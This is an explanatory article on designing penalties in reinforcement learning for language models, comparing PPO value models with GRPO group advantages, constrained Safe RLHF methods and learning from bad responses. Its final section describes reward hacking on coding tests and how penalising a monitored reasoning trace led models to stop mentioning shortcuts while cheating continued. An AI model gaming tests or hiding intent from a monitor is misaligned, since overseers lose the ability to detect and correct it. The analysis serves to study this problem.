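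*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a reward that combines tests, rules and a judge model. The largest part of the reward depends on whether the model's fix passes every test, including those that passed before the fix. Rules deduct points for sloppy work, such as garbled text, repeated tool calls or calls with missing parameters, whether or not the fix succeeds. A judge model checks for faults that depend on context, such as not testing a fix.

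The judge was also trained with penalties. Its score for each recorded session was the fraction of real faults it found, minus a fixed amount for each fault it reported that did not exist. With a deduction of 0.2, a judge that finds three of four real faults and reports one false one scores 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. In a session without faults, the score starts at 1 before deductions. The deduction matters because a false report would train the coding model to avoid something harmless.

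Checks can also fail for technical reasons. The Kuaishou team audited its early training sessions and found that about 16% contained at least one failure of the test environment. Bugs in one group corrupted 6–7% of test results, in effect reversing the reward. Errors at that rate are harmful when the outcome being checked is common, but they would make a penalty for a rare outcome useless. If violations occurred once in 1,000 responses and a check gave the wrong answer 6.5% of the time, only about 1.4% of its penalties would fall on real violations. At an error rate of 1%, roughly the level the team reached after its repairs, the share would still be 9%.

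### A value for every token

PPO deals with the single final score by training a critic, which language model researchers usually call a value model, to predict that score from the text so far. Suppose an acceptable reply scores 1 and an insulting one scores −1. The value model predicts 0.9 until the insult, then −0.9 until the end, where the true score is −1.

The parameter λ, which also controls eligibility traces, sets how far the trainer relies on the value model's predictions when calculating each token's advantage. With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the prediction, so the insulting token gets −1.8, the last token gets −0.1 and the rest get 0. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final score minus the prediction made just before the token, so every token up to and including the insult gets −1.9 and every token after it gets −0.1. Setting λ to 1 gives a lot of harmless text a negative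 advantage but depends less on the value model being right. Trainers often choose a λ just below 1 and raise it for longer responses.

GRPO has no value model. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. It therefore penalises the greeting in an insulting reply as much as the insult itself. This partly evens out over many replies, because the same greeting also occurs in polite ones.

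A value model can also use information that the language model won't have when it is in use. Kuaishou's value model is given the test results and the later part of the session, which makes its predictions more accurate without changing what the language model receives. The team discards the value model after training.

### What a group teaches about a rare violation

GRPO normally calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven acceptable responses score 1 and one violation scores −1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. Each acceptable response then gets an advantage of about +0.38, and the violation gets about −2.65.

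Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would give the same numbers. When a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart they are, so a trainer can't fix a penalty that isn't working in such a group by making it larger.

With three different scores, a larger penalty does have an effect, but it may be a bad one. Suppose four responses are right and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and one breaks a rule:

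| Response | Advantage if the violation scores −1 | Advantage if it scores −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (4) | +0.90 | +0.39 |
| Wrong (3) | −0.54 | +0.36 |
| Violation (1) | −1.98 | −2.65 |

With the larger penalty, training encourages wrong answers almost as strongly as right ones. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the size of the penalty affects the updates again. The updates then become very large whenever a violation occurs, much as one fall caused most of the critic's errors in the earlier example.

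The model learns nothing about the penalty from a group of responses that contains no violation. If one response in 1,000 is a violation, the chance that a group of eight contains none is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%. Even with groups of 64, about 94% would contain none. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the same problem with rewards. If the model first solves a hard problem on its tenth attempt, a group of eight attempts gives no signal.

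That calculation assumes that every prompt is equally risky, which is unlikely. If one prompt in 500 provokes a violation half the time and the others never do, the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. But a group of eight responses to such a prompt has a 99.2% chance of including both good and bad ones. A trainer who can find these prompts should take most samples from them.

A value model can learn something from a single response, because it compares the score with its own prediction instead of with other responses. If it has learned from earlier violations that a certain turn in the conversation is risky, it can also penalise that turn when λ is low, even if the reply ends well. But it has to learn this from the same one violation in 1,000, so replacing group comparisons with a value model doesn't remove the shortage of examples.

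### Which methods developers use

Developers train language models both with and without critics, also called value models. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, did well with GRPO. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialised models whose skills it then merged into its V4 models. Interest in critics has revived for agents, which may take dozens of turns and use tools before anyone can score the result.

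Kuaishou chose PPO partly because of how coding agents work. When a session becomes too long, the software may summarise it or hand part of it to a second agent. One session then produces several training samples that begin differently but share one outcome, and it isn't clear which of them should be grouped together. The team also wanted to penalise one bad tool call without penalising the rest of the session equally.

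Training on groups of responses also causes delays, because a group can't be used until its slowest response is finished, by which time the model may have changed. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one response per prompt as soon as it is complete, with a value model in place of the group. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, this method raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for a version of GRPO with the same safeguards against outdated data. On four sets of mathematics problems, it was ahead by about 4 percentage points. Its developers also used it to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

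The team trained the value model on a large set of examples beforehand, updated it twice for every update of the language model, and froze some of its layers to keep training stable. A simpler baseline, the average of the last eight scores on the same prompt, did much worse. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced a light version of the method without the preliminary training and found that it consistently lagged behind GRPO early on. The proposed remedy is to start with group comparisons and switch to single responses once the value model is accurate enough.

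An untrained value model may never catch up on long tasks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compares methods on agent tasks of three lengths:

| Task length | PPO | GRPO | Agentic ESOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | Ineffective | 40.6% | 53.1% |

On the longest tasks, the critic failed to learn reliable values from a single final reward. Agentic ESOpt avoids this problem with an evolution strategy, which randomly changes the model's parameters and moves them towards the changes that score better, without working out which actions led to the reward.

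Wei and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the critic's advantage lasting longer on longer tasks. They had given their critics preliminary training and access to the grading tests, which may explain the difference. In one of their tests, a small model carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer, with up to 64 turns per task. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 or 512 sessions. PPO with 128 sessions matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours against 342. With batches of 2,048, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO reached the same level with 18–29% less computing than PPO. Each setting had only one training run.

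Their explanation is that a critic's updates are less noisy but also slightly misdirected. They estimate how well an update points in the best direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here B is the batch size, c is the score a method would reach with unlimited data, and ν measures the method's noise. Suppose c is 0.8 and ν is 500 with a critic, while c is 0.95 and ν is 2,000 with groups. With a batch of 128, updates score 0.36 with the critic and 0.23 with groups. With a batch of 4,096, they score 0.76 and 0.78. Groups overtake the critic because a larger batch reduces noise but can't correct a wrong direction. The formula closely matched measurements on simulated robots, but the team took no such measurements on language models.

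This also bears on the results of Hou and colleagues, who used batches of 128, a size at which Wei and colleagues would expect a good critic to perform better. Neither comparison measured rare violations, so the case for a value model when violations are rare rests on the general argument that it learns more from each response.

### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

When one reward model scores everything, a very useful answer can score well despite some harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. People judged which of two responses was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also marked each response as safe or unsafe, so that the cost model could learn to give harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The team then trained the language model using PPO, with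 separate critics for reward and cost and a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight on harm. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies to their test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2.5%. An adjustable weight also balanced helpfulness and harm better than the fixed weights they tried.

The limit in that method applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed Rectified Policy Optimization, which counts only the positive costs. This raises the average in the example to 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

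Other successors changed how the trainer finds the penalty weight. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang et al., 2024) calculates it before training, from samples of the original model's responses. This works because language-model training usually includes a second penalty, for moving too far from the original model, which keeps some probability on every response the original would give. In the earlier example of X and Y, no fixed weight guaranteed the right mixture. With the second penalty and an original model that chose X and Y equally often, a weight of 2 on the first penalty gives exactly the equal mix.

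Chittepu and colleagues (2025) were more concerned with errors in the estimate of harm. Their method trains against a stricter limit than the real one, then tests the finished model on separate data and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the real limit. The guarantee still depends on the cost model, because a harm that the cost model doesn't detect has no effect on the test.

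In GRPO, if the trainer subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, raising the penalty's weight has no effect in a group with only two distinct scores. The trainer can avoid this by calculating the advantages for reward and penalty separately and applying the weight afterwards.

### Learning from bad responses and good ones

A penalty makes a response less likely but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Suppose that at one point in a conversation a model continues with an insult 60% of the time, a polite refusal 30% of the time and gibberish 10% of the time. If training cuts the insult to 20% and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, both double, the refusal to 60% and gibberish to 20%.

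In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from each kind of feedback. They trained three language models on problems with checkable answers. One version of each model learned only from its correct responses, another only from its incorrect ones, and a third from both.

Models trained only on correct responses soon settled on a few familiar solutions and wrote shorter answers, while those trained only on incorrect responses kept trying varied solutions and wrote longer ones. A model already specialised in mathematics earned more reward with either kind of feedback, but less than with both together. A model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one got worse with either kind alone. The third, a general model without further training, learned to guess answers without working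 them out when trained only on correct responses. When trained only on incorrect ones, its reward rose and fell without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled text, as one would expect if probability keeps moving from likely words to the remaining ones.

An earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found that learning from mistakes alone consistently improved the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, it only matched ordinary training on that measure, and only with the mathematics model.

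They also varied the weight of the two kinds of feedback. The results depended mainly on the ratio between them, and giving mistakes twice the weight of successes worked best on new problems. Much heavier penalties made the model overcautious and slowed its learning. The effect also depended on which words were penalised. Penalising words to which the model had assigned a high probability led it to try alternatives, while penalising words that were already unlikely made its responses less varied.

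The "bad" responses in this study were wrong answers, which are common and easy to detect. A trainer penalising insults has far fewer examples, and a polite reply isn't the opposite of an insult in the way a right answer is the opposite of a wrong one. Still, the study is a good reason to pair penalties with examples of acceptable behaviour in the same situations.

### Penalising the sign of a behaviour

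A penalty discourages whatever triggers it. If the penalty depends on a monitor detecting certain evidence of a behaviour, a model can avoid it either by stopping the behaviour or by no longer producing that evidence.

Suppose a shortcut in a coding task, such as special-casing the tests instead of fixing the program, scores 0.5 more than honest work, and the penalty for getting caught is 1. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions there and 10% of those it doesn't. If honest work scores 0, a mentioned shortcut scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 on average and an unmentioned one scores 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, so training favours the unmentioned shortcut. This can happen without the model intending to conceal anything, because training makes higher-scoring responses more common. Raising the penalty to 6 would make honest work the best choice in this example,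 but no penalty would be large enough if the monitor caught none of the unmentioned shortcuts.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. Signs of this intent largely disappeared from the reasoning, but much of the cheating continued.

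Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a more recent case, a small training run that was not part of any production model. The penalty for shortcuts applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

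If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked progress by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them in the other run, though it comes from only one pair of runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because a model can also learn to take more shortcuts just from the reward they earn.

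If developers don't penalise a model's reasoning, they can use it to find shortcuts and fix the tasks that reward them. The Kuaishou team deducts points for some features of its model's reasoning, such as repetition and misplaced tool calls. These penalties target the form of the text rather than admissions of misconduct, so they give the model less reason to omit a shortcut from its reasoning. However, they still put some training pressure on the text that a monitor would have to read.
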